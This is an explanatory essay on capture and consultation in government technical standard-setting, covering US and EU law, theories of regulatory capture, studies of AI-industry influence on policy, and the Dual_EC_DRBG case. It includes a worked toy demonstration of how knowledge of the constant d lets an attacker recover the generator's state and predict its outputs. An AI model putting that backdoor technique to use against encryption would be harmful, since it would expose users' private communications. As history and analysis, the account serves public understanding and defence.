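# Capture and the choice of consulted parties in government technical standard-setting

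## How government technical standards are made and why they matter

A technical standard is a written specification or method that a government, a buyer or an industry expects products, tests or organisations to follow. Standards set the shape of a plug and how a laboratory measures lead in paint. The U.S. *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* defines them as "performance-based or design-specific technical specifications and related management systems practices". A performance standard for a fire door would require it to hold back flames for an hour, while a design standard would give the thickness of the steel. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-119* (2016) also includes definitions of terms, test methods, sampling procedures and data formats.

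Officials seldom know enough to write technical standards alone, so they ask manufacturers, academics, other agencies and campaign groups. Anyone whose views they seek or receive during drafting is a consulted party. Stakeholder selection covers the decisions and the practical barriers, such as fees and travel, that determine who is consulted, when, and on which text. Consultation also gives outsiders a chance to steer a text towards their own interests and away from the public interest. Scholars of regulation call it capture when outsiders do this repeatedly.

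### The life of a standard

Suppose a manufacturer wants a common test for bicycle helmets. It takes a proposal to a standard-setting body, an agency or private organisation that drafts, approves and maintains technical standards. The body's members decide whether to accept the work and what it should cover. Which standards get developed depends heavily on who submits proposals. Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) respond to proposals from their members rather than setting their own agenda.

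A working group then writes the draft. Its members are usually specialists whose employers pay for their time, and they make most of the choices that later look merely technical, such as the height from which the helmet falls and the force that counts as a failure. Once the group has a text it can defend, the body circulates it for comment. An outsider who first sees the helmet draft at this point can still argue about the drop height, but will find it much harder to persuade the group to use a different kind of test. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) recognised this problem in 2000 and agreed that international bodies should announce new work while amendments are still possible.

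Members of a private body then vote on whether to approve the standard, while in an agency an official signs it. In ISO and IEC each national delegation has an equal vote. Once approved, the standard needs maintenance. According to Fort, ISO and IEC usually revise standards every five years, although a committee can reopen a text whenever it chooses. A body can also withdraw a standard, formally removing all or part of it from the set the body approves for use.

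Laws do not always keep up with these changes. A US regulation that cites one edition of the helmet test keeps citing it until the agency amends the regulation. The Office of Management and Budget therefore tells agencies to review such references every three to five years, or sooner if there is an urgent health or safety concern. An agency may keep the older edition if the new one would raise costs without enough benefit, but it should explain why.

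### Three routes to a government standard

**An agency writes the standard itself.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, publishes two series on computer security. Its Federal Information Processing Standards, which the Secretary of Commerce approves, bind federal agencies except in national security systems. Its special publications are guidance, but they can be binding in practice because a binding standard or a purchasing rule may accept only the methods that a special publication lists. NIST issued Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator, in a special publication. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects government communications and intercepts foreign ones, supplied the generator.

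**An agency can adopt a private body's standard** by citing the text in a regulation or a contract, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. US policy favors this route. *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, the Department of Energy's short summary of the statute, describes the government as moving from "a developer of internal standards to a customer of external standards". The case for this is good because the government saves the cost of drafting, suppliers do not have to build a separate version for public buyers, and the people who write the specification know how the product works.

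A government can ask a private body to write a standard, as the European Union does. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, the European Commission sends a request to one of three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI. The request sets out the required content and a deadline, and the organisation has one month to say whether it accepts. When the draft is ready, the Commission and the organisation check it against the request. If the text satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

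A standard written in this way is called a harmonised standard, and the citation gives it an unusual legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may prove compliance another way, but most would rather follow the standard than construct their own proof.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

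The European Union defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", and the United States also treats most standards as voluntary. In practice, though, a company may have little choice but to comply.

Procurement is the clearest example of how government standards affect private customers. When a government buys only products that meet a standard, suppliers that want its business must comply. US federal agencies, for example, may buy only cryptographic products that have passed testing against NIST's standards. Many suppliers will sell the same version to everyone else because a second production line costs money, so private customers also get the design the standard favours.

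Certification works alongside procurement. A laboratory or auditor checks a product against the standard and issues a certificate, which customers and insurers may then demand. The Office of Management and Budget uses the wider term conformity assessment, which also covers inspection and a supplier's own declaration that its product conforms. The checker works from the written test, so if our helmet standard has no test for a glancing blow, a certified helmet may protect poorly against one.

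Fort notes that voluntary standards become mandatory when policymakers refer to them in regulation, and that ISO and IEC keep most of their standards behind a paywall because sales help fund the two organizations. A member of the public may therefore have to pay to read part of the law. WTO members must also use relevant international standards, where they exist, as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A committee decision in Geneva can therefore shape the law of countries that sent nobody to the meeting.

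Courts also give standards force, though of a weaker kind. In American negligence cases, a company can offer its compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care, and a plaintiff can point to a departure from it, but neither is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for lacking working radio receivers even though the towing trade had no general custom of carrying them. Compliance still helps a defendant, and companies know this when they help to write a standard.

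### What US law requires, and what it leaves out

Two bodies of American law bear on consultation, but neither covers all of it. One concerns the use of private standards, and the other concerns advice to the government.

The 1995 technology transfer act, which President Clinton signed in March 1996, requires federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies". Agencies must consult those bodies, and must take part in their work when this serves the public interest and fits their missions and budgets. An agency may use another standard if compliance would be unlawful "or otherwise impractical", but its head must send the reasons to the Office of Management and Budget. U.S. Congress left the phrase "voluntary consensus" undefined in that section. Circular A-119 fills the gap with five attributes:

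- *Openness*: interested parties have meaningful opportunities to take part, without discrimination, and the procedures are transparent.
- *Balance*: a broad range of parties is meaningfully involved, "with no single interest dominating the decision-making".
- *Due process*: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice of meetings, and allows enough time to study drafts and prepare objections. Participants can see one another's views and objections, and there is a fair and impartial way to resolve conflicts.
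- *Appeals*: an impartial process exists for procedural appeals.
- *Consensus*: there is "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", after fair and open consideration of comments and objections.

The circular's appeals attribute lets a participant appeal because the chair ignored the rules, but it does not guarantee an appeal on the ground that the approved text is technically wrong.

These definitions were shaped by consultation. The Office of Management and Budget received about 70 comments in its first round and more than 80 on its 2014 draft, from companies, trade associations, academics, public interest groups and standard-setting bodies, among others. The draft would have required opportunities to participate "at all stages", but the office deleted the phrase after many commenters objected to the burden. It also cut back a proposed right of "full access" to other participants'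 views. Other changes suggested by commenters made the text stricter, including the words about a single dominant interest.

The larger gaps concern scope. The five attributes describe private consensus bodies, and an agency that writes its own standard does not have to follow them. Where consensus standards are impractical, agencies can also use other privately written standards that are already widely used in the market, such as those of an industry consortium with restricted membership. Even for consensus standards, an agency weighs the body's procedures alongside factors such as cost, the protection the standard offers and any barriers that keep small firms or public interest groups out. The circular also creates no new grounds for judicial review, so a group shut out of a drafting committee cannot sue an agency on the basis of the circular alone.

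The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024), covers groups that advise the government directly but leave the decision to it. The Act applies to any committee, panel, task force or similar group that an agency establishes or "utilizes" to obtain advice or recommendations. Such a group needs a charter before it can meet, a membership fairly balanced in points of view, and safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or the official who appointed it. The public can attend meetings, submit statements and inspect the papers; an agency that closes a session must give its reasons in writing. A federal officer attends every meeting, and the committee keeps detailed minutes.

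That is a demanding regime, and much ordinary consultation falls outside it. The statute excludes committees made up wholly of federal officers and employees, so NIST can take advice from the NSA without a charter or an open meeting. It exempts the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve, and treats committees of the National Academy of Sciences separately. The regulations list further examples. The General Services Administration's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) reissued them with effect from 16 December 2025, and the current text is in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), part of the online edition of federal regulations. Among the activities not covered are:

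- workshops, roundtables, listening sessions and other meetings at which an agency seeks individual advice and not a collective recommendation;
- groups that meet officials to exchange facts or information;
- meetings with existing organisations, such as trade associations or advocacy groups, that bring views they have already formed;
- committees that outsiders create and the executive branch does not actually manage or control;
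- meetings at which an agency helps the private sector to develop guidance for itself.

These exclusions are sensible, because an engineer at NIST could hardly work if every telephone call to a manufacturer required a charter and a notice in the Federal Register. But they also let an agency hear from the same few companies many times, in separate conversations, without assembling a balanced group. The rules are also weaker for subcommittees. The statutory definition of an advisory committee includes "any subcommittee or other subgroup", but the eCFR text generally exempts a subcommittee from the requirements if it reports only to its parent committee. Detailed drafting can then take place in a smaller group that need not meet in public.

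### The European counterpart

Regulation 1025/2012 requires standard-setting bodies to "encourage and facilitate" appropriate representation and effective participation of all relevant stakeholders, including small firms, consumer organisations, and environmental and social groups, some of which receive EU money for the purpose. The duty covers proposals for new work, technical discussion, comments on drafts and later revision, but not voting. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request or to adopt, revise or withdraw a requested standard. Consumer groups can therefore give their views at almost every stage but have no vote on these decisions, though they can try to persuade a national body to take up their view. Unlike the American definition of balance, the duty also sets no limit on a dominant interest.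 ECOS (2025), a coalition of environmental groups that works on standards, wrote in December 2025 that the regulation had improved the delivery of standards for EU policy but that balanced participation and speed remained major challenges.

### Standards for testing AI

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A simple one gives the model several hundred questions and scores the answers. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, for instance by getting a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. Standards for this work specify how to run a test and report the result. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies that mainly empirical test methods will ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards based on "less objective" factors. That advice may not suit AI testing well, because people still disagree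 about what counts as a failure.

Several bodies now write these standards. ISO and IEC have a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which has published documents on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee, JTC 21, which drafts harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act and draws its experts largely from industry. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were to rest on those standards, but lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

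In the United States, this work is done by NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce charged CAISI in June 2025 with developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and with helping industry develop voluntary standards. By February 2026 it had released draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations for public comment. It also works with outside organisations through the NIST AI Consortium. Meetings held to help companies write their own standards would seem to fit the last exclusion in the advisory committee regulations almost word for word. If so, the Federal Advisory Committee Act would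 not require CAISI to invite a balanced group or open the meetings to the public.

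## What capture is, and how it differs from legitimate influence

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Firms often prefer barriers to cash because they would have to share a subsidy with any new competitors. Technical rules can act as barriers. Stigler noted that building trade unions had used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials.

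Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted low limits, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. He therefore expected stricter limits where farms had few trucks, where the average railroad haul was short and where the roads were poor. For four-wheel trucks, all three predictions held across 48 states, and the three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for about a quarter, and road quality had no clear effect.

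Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson to explain the industry's success. As ProMarket (2021), an online magazine from the University of Chicago, summarises the argument, a compact group of producers can organise, lobby and pay for campaigns more easily than a large, poorly informed public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers have identified it with the idea ever since.

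The truck study shows that the limits matched the interests of railroads and farmers, but it is much weaker evidence of how the limits came about. Almost any rule makes someone richer, so researchers who infer a law's real purpose from its effects, as Stigler thought they should, will nearly always find a winner. Another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

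### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a definition that does not rest on effects alone. In their account, capture occurs when an industry, by its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

- a defensible account of the public interest, specific enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong;
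- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the interested party;
- action and intent by that party, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Suppose a committee lowers the height from which it drops bicycle helmets in a safety test. To show capture, a critic would first have to say what the test is for, perhaps preventing as many head injuries as possible at a price most cyclists will pay. The critic would then have to show, perhaps with crash data, that the new test passes helmets that fail in common accidents. Finally, the critic would need evidence, such as emails or minutes, that manufacturers pushed for the lower drop and knew what it would do. Carpenter and Moss require this evidence of action even if the manufacturers saved money and so had a motive.

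They also warn against reading too much into a colourful document. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission because it could be made useful to the railroads. The letter proves only that Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' point of view, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof of capture.

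The first part of the test, which requires an account of the public interest, causes the most trouble. Some scholars identify the public interest with what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, and others calculate it from costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss let critics choose their own account, as long as they state and defend it. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that critics could start from the purposes written into statutes. This works fairly well for a standard with one clear purpose, but less well when a law lists several, such as safety, innovation and competitiveness.

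Intent is also hard to prove, because few companies write down that they mean to harm the public. Carpenter and Moss admit that they may miss real cases, but they think false accusations are currently far more common. They regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, as probably the closest American example of a case that meets all three parts. Stigler noted that the board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. But Carpenter and Moss say that even in this case, proof that the airlines caused the policy is still hard to find.

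A critic would also look for a pattern, either across several decisions on the same text or across several standards. A company that wins one argument over one clause has not captured a standard, even if the committee chose badly.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of a rule, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a new rule and a new agency. A weakly captured helmet test might let through some poor helmets and still prevent many injuries. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. If so, evidence of capture will usually be a reason to repair a standard rather than abolish it.

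Capture can push rules in different directions. Stigler worried mostly about rules that kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms make a rule or its enforcement weaker than the public interest requires. An example would be a test that every existing product passes, if the makers of those products had worked to get it.

### Influence that is not capture

Open lobbying is the form of influence easiest to distinguish from capture. A company that publishes its arguments and asks an agency to accept them is doing what public consultation invites it to do, though it may still have an advantage. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) reviews studies of public comments on US rules. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, but later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, with more data, found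 that it did. But in Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, in Love's view to build a record that would stand up in court.

Dependence on another party's knowledge is more dangerous, because the agency may be unable to tell good advice from bad. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which are "not disinterested". Dependence makes it possible for an adviser to steer the agency, but even an adviser on whom the agency depends entirely may give honest advice for years.

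A party can also win by submitting more material than its opponents can afford to read. US agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law sets no limit on their length. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls the absence of such limits "filter failure", a phrase she took from the writer Clay Shirky. As letters, memoranda and petitions pile up, groups with little money drop out because they can't afford to read them. The agency is left with one well-funded side, which can also threaten to sue. Wagner calls this information capture, even when nobody set out to overwhelm anyone. Carpenter and Moss's definition would exclude those unintended cases, but it could cover a company that repeatedly and deliberately overloaded a committee with documents, if the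 standard became worse as a result.

A shared outlook is harder to classify. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators pick up beliefs from the people around them. According to ProMarket, he says regulators are more readily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. In one of his examples, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised Citibank, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest during a lawsuit over the bank's late fees. Under the rule, only the law of South Dakota, where the bank had placed its credit card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the office and ruled for Citibank.

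Kwak does not claim that this proves capture. The office could argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper, and a policy that ends badly may still have been a reasonable choice. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology", and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he conceded that regulatory decisions have too many causes to isolate the effect of cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss require the same evidence here as for any other kind of capture, so a change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit.

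Capture also differs from plain error. A committee can choose a bad test because it misread a study or ran out of time, and one manufacturer may profit by luck. The finished text will look the same whether the committee made a mistake or the manufacturer steered it, so an investigator needs the drafts, the objections and the name of whoever proposed the test to tell which happened.

### What studies of AI policy have found

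Most research on capture in AI concerns policy in general, including technical standards. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

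| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting includes choosing topics for discussion, but interviewees also described companies promoting their own safety policies as the default for future regulation and choosing the measures by which others would judge harm or fairness. Information management meant withholding unfavourable facts or publicising flattering ones. Wagner's information overload came up only once, when an interviewee mentioned the many industry comments on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. One other person suggested that companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standard-setting bodies.

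Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many were concerned about the level of industry influence. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in fifteen interviews, but no other goal came up in as many as half of the interviews. This spread of goals shows how hard it would be to agree on the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test.

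These counts show what a small group of informed people thought important, after the interviewer gave them a list. They do not measure how often companies used each channel or whether it worked. Wei and colleagues did not choose interviewees at random, and they deliberately left out influence that benefits the public. The interviews also predate most of the current rules and institutions.

Later studies use larger bodies of text. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most frequent categories were influence over public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues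 say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their categories are wider than Carpenter and Moss's, because a company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily influenced anyone who writes the rules.

Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten US federal agencies, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming agencies with evidence. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work.

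Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is a fair reading of the data, but a count of citations does not show how much effort a comment takes to read, which is Wagner's concern, or whether the agency followed the comment's advice. It also leaves out private meetings and drafting groups, where a company does not need to cite anything.

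### The argument for close industry involvement

Wei and colleagues themselves call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. People who want to go further and give companies a central role in drafting can argue from three premises.

The first is that developers hold the relevant knowledge. A company that has trained an AI model knows what data it used, where the model fails in daily use and which tests give different results each time. An outsider without this knowledge may design a careful test of the wrong thing. Critics answer that companies choose what to share. Wei's interviewees complained, for example, that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, so companies created part of the knowledge gap themselves. Tran's results also give little reason to think that businesses bring more documented evidence than anyone else.

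Defenders can reply that the most useful knowledge is often unpublished, so a count of citations will miss it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who had once worked for the government on preventing cybercrime. The staffer said they offered "genuinely helpful information" along with points that suited the company. Officials who refused to hear them would have missed the helpful information as well as the company's points.

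The second premise is that unworkable standards go unused. Developers who update their models every week will skip a test that takes a month, or run it for show. Companies can warn a committee of this before it publishes the standard. The premise is plausible, though it rests on incentives rather than a record of which standards failed. Companies may also call a standard unworkable when it is only expensive for them, and a government can mandate a standard that companies dislike.

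A bad test stays uninformative even when the government requires it, and cost is also part of the public interest. A test that only the richest companies can afford may drive out their smaller competitors, which is the result Stigler feared. The sensible response to a claim that a test is unworkable is to ask for figures and have someone other than the claimant check them.

The third premise is that agencies cannot hire enough experts. One academic told Wei and colleagues that some government posts are unfunded or depend on third-party money. Others expected companies to recruit the officials who had written the first AI rules. Critics reply that the shortage is a political choice that leaves agencies more reliant on companies. Wei and colleagues suggest that fully funding NIST would reduce this reliance. An agency also needs fewer people to check a draft than to write one.

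Part of the reply is that an agency required to publish guidance this year cannot wait for a larger budget. Staff who stay away from industry may also lose touch with a field that changes every few months. Wei and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that limits on movement between government and industry must be balanced against the government's need for top technical expertise.

If all three premises are true, an agency has to hear from developers early and often, but it does not follow that developers should write the text or vote on it. Defenders of closer involvement would say that some knowledge comes out only when people work on a draft together, which seems right for many technical questions. The risk of drafting together depends largely on whether any other participant can tell when a developer is wrong.

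### Hard cases

A manufacturer might propose a helmet test that predicts injuries better than any alternative, but that only its own helmets currently pass. Adopting the test would make the manufacturer a great deal of money, but it would not be capture, because the standard would not have moved away from the public interest. It is hard to know that the test really is the best, so someone other than the manufacturer has to compare it with the alternatives, using criteria the manufacturer did not choose. If the manufacturer got its way by shutting a rival out of the meeting, it behaved badly even if the rival's proposal was worse, and the committee should treat that as a breach of procedure.

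A government agency can capture a regulation too, because capture isn't limited to regulated industries. Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of industry, but they call this a convenient shorthand and say that other interests, such as unions or activists, can also capture a regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all have reasons to sway an AI regulator. The NSA's part in the Dual_EC_DRBG standard will illustrate how a public body can do the same.

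A public body can, however, claim to be serving the public. Suppose an intelligence agency persuades a standard-setting body to accept a weakness that helps the agency read foreign messages. The agency might say the public gains more from the intelligence than it loses in privacy. A critic could answer that the standard exists to protect its users, who never agreed to the exchange. They cannot agree on whether the standard has shifted away from the public interest until they settle which account of the public interest applies. The third part of the test is also hard to apply, because the evidence of intent may be classified.

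**Everyone follows the rules, but only the companies can afford to attend every meeting.** A committee announces its meetings, admits anyone who applies and answers every objection. Four companies send engineers to each session, while a consumer group can pay for one trip a year. After two years, the standard suits the companies. Wagner could call this information capture even if the engineers had argued in good faith throughout. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, it would be capture only if the companies had knowingly pushed the standard away from the public interest, for instance by adding meetings and documents until the consumer group gave up.

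The stricter definition of capture seems better for accusing a company, because it protects engineers who only attended and gave their opinions. But it is a poor guide to when a committee should act. The consumer group's absence is a problem of stakeholder selection from the first meeting, and the committee can pay for the group's train tickets without proving that anyone meant harm.

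## Dependence on one expert adviser: the Dual_EC_DRBG standard

In June 2006 NIST published SP 800-90, which gave software makers four methods of generating random numbers. The NSA had supplied one of them, the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator (Dual_EC_DRBG), and chosen two constants it uses. Anyone who knows a certain relationship between the two constants can predict the numbers the method produces. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves, so it relied largely on the NSA to judge whether the NSA's own method was safe.

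Outsiders can follow the drafting in unusual detail because NIST released emails, drafts and meeting notes, many of them after freedom-of-information requests. NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016) indexes these records.

### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server agree on a key, a long secret number they use to scramble what they send. An eavesdropper who works out the key can read everything, however good the scrambling is, so the key has to come from numbers that no outsider can predict.

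Computers collect unpredictable data from physical events, such as the timing of keystrokes, but too slowly to make all the encryption keys they need. A random-bit generator turns a small amount of this data, called the seed, into a long stream of numbers. The generator holds a secret number called its state. For each request, it calculates an output from the state and then replaces the state. The method is public, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

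In TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, a server sends some random numbers unencrypted at the start of each connection, and it may then use the same generator to produce its secret numbers. A safe generator's outputs must therefore reveal nothing about its internal state.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

Dual_EC_DRBG calculates with points on an elliptic curve. A point is a pair of whole numbers (x, y), each smaller than a fixed prime number p, for which y² and x³ + ax + b leave the same remainder when divided by p. Project Bullrun's *Description of Dual EC* explains that any two points can be added to give another point on the curve. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. A computer can do this quickly even if s has 78 digits, but nobody has found a practical way to find s from Q and sQ on a large, well-chosen curve.

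The standard lists two public points, P and Q, for each of three curves. On the smallest curve the state s is a secret 256-bit number. John Kelsey of NIST, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, sets out the steps that the generator repeats:

1. Calculate sQ and take its x-coordinate. Drop the first 16 bits and output the other 240.
2. Calculate sP and take its x-coordinate as the next state.

On these curves there is always some number d for which P = dQ. If P and Q came from a random process, nobody would know d, and finding it would mean solving the hard problem of working backwards from the points. But a designer who picked d first and then calculated P from Q would know it, and the points would look the same as random ones.

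Suppose an attacker knows d and sees the whole x-coordinate of sQ. The curve's equation gives the matching y-coordinate, apart from a choice of sign that makes no difference here. The attacker now has the point sQ and multiplies it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The attacker has found it without learning s and can now compute the generator's later outputs.

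This example illustrates the attack on the small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, so that P = 3Q = (10, 6). The secret state is s = 2. To keep the numbers small, this generator drops no bits.

| Who calculates | Calculation | Point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 2Q | (6, 3) | Output 6 |
| Generator | 2P | (16, 13) | Next state 16, kept secret |
| Attacker | 3 × (6, 3) | (16, 13) | Recovered state 16 |
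| Attacker | 16Q | (10, 11) | Predicted next output 10 |

The attacker sees only the 6. Putting x = 6 into the equation gives y² = 230, which leaves a remainder of 9, so y is 3 or 14. Tripling (6, 3) gives (16, 13), and tripling (6, 14) gives (16, 4), so the recovered state is 16 either way. That state gives 10 as the next output, which matches the generator's. The attacker can then compute the following state, 7, and the output after that, 0.

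The real curve is too large for anyone to find d by trying every possibility, as they could on this small one, so only someone who already has d can make the attack work.

The 16 missing bits do little to stop the attack, because a computer can try all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. About half match no point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,000 possible states. The attacker runs each one forward and compares the result with the next part of the real output. Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, tested the attack with their own points for *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, and 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state every time. They suggested dropping about half of each x-coordinate instead, which would leave 2¹²⁸ guesses, far too many for any computer to try.

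The attack also works on real software. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe an experiment they ran with seven colleagues on four libraries of ready-made code for TLS. They did not know d for the official points, so they substituted points for which they did. They first had to repair a bug in one library that stopped the generator from working. On a cluster of 16 processors, breaking a connection took at most about 2.4 seconds with the C version of RSA Security's BSAFE library and about 64 minutes with the Java version. The Java version took longer because it revealed only 28 consecutive bytes of output, so the attacker had to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16.

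### Who wrote the standard, and who could check it

Dual_EC_DRBG began in a banking standard, X9.82. X9, the financial industry's standards committee, had started this work on random numbers in 1998 under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The project had made little progress when Kelsey joined NIST and came onto it in 2003, but Dual_EC_DRBG was already in the draft. Kelsey describes X9.82 as having become mainly a US government effort by NIST and the NSA, with some help from CSE, the NSA's Canadian counterpart. NIST then wrote SP 800-90 alongside it, with much the same people and text.

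NIST supplied two of the four methods in SP 800-90, and the NSA supplied the other two. NIST's staff concentrated on their own methods and others of the same family, which use ciphers and related tools that the staff understood well. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, later wrote in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, that NIST had no one with expertise in elliptic curves at the time. In notes on an early draft, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" beside a passage on the elliptic-curve method's security, and asked for someone with the right mathematics, perhaps "one of the NSA guys", to look it over.

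The argument for including the method was that its security would rest on one well-studied mathematical problem. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, but a cautious designer with no need for speed might prefer it. Don Johnson of the company Entrust, who presented the method at a NIST workshop in July 2004, said that it offered "increased assurance".

NIST also had grounds for trusting the NSA. In the 1970s the NSA had changed part of the Data Encryption Standard without explanation, and many people suspected sabotage. Academic cryptographers later discovered that the change protected the cipher against an attack they had not known about. The NSA had also improved a NIST hash function. But it had pushed for a shorter key in the Data Encryption Standard, which weakened the cipher. The law required NIST to consult the NSA in any case, though NIST did not have to accept the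 advice.

Few outsiders could see that the NSA was involved. SP 800-90 named only Kelsey and Elaine Barker, both of NIST, as authors. Bernstein and colleagues found no document published at the time that identified the NSA as the source of Dual_EC_DRBG.

Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, argue that the NSA deliberately delayed academic review of the method by starting with ANSI and ISO, and so "skillfully avoided early public examination". University cryptographers play a large part in reviewing proposals at NIST. ANSI has few university members because its membership fees are high, and ISO admits only national standards bodies. The NSA then pressed NIST for approval, saying that it needed NIST validation for devices already running the method.

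The ISO episode fits this account. In 2003 ISO had its own draft on random numbers, without Dual_EC_DRBG, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement, based on X9.82, that included the NSA's P and Q. ISO's 2005 standard included Dual_EC_DRBG.

The standard's route through ANSI and ISO is documented, but the motive for it is Kostyuk and Landau's inference. X9 was an ordinary place to write a banking standard. If there was a plan, it gave the NSA limited protection, because NIST decided to publish its own version partly to get comments from academics, who soon found problems.

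### Where P and Q came from

In October 2004, Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that P was the curve's usual starting point and that Q was, in essence, "the public key for some random private key". This meant that somebody had picked a secret number and multiplied P by it to get Q. Whoever kept that number could calculate d from it in one step.

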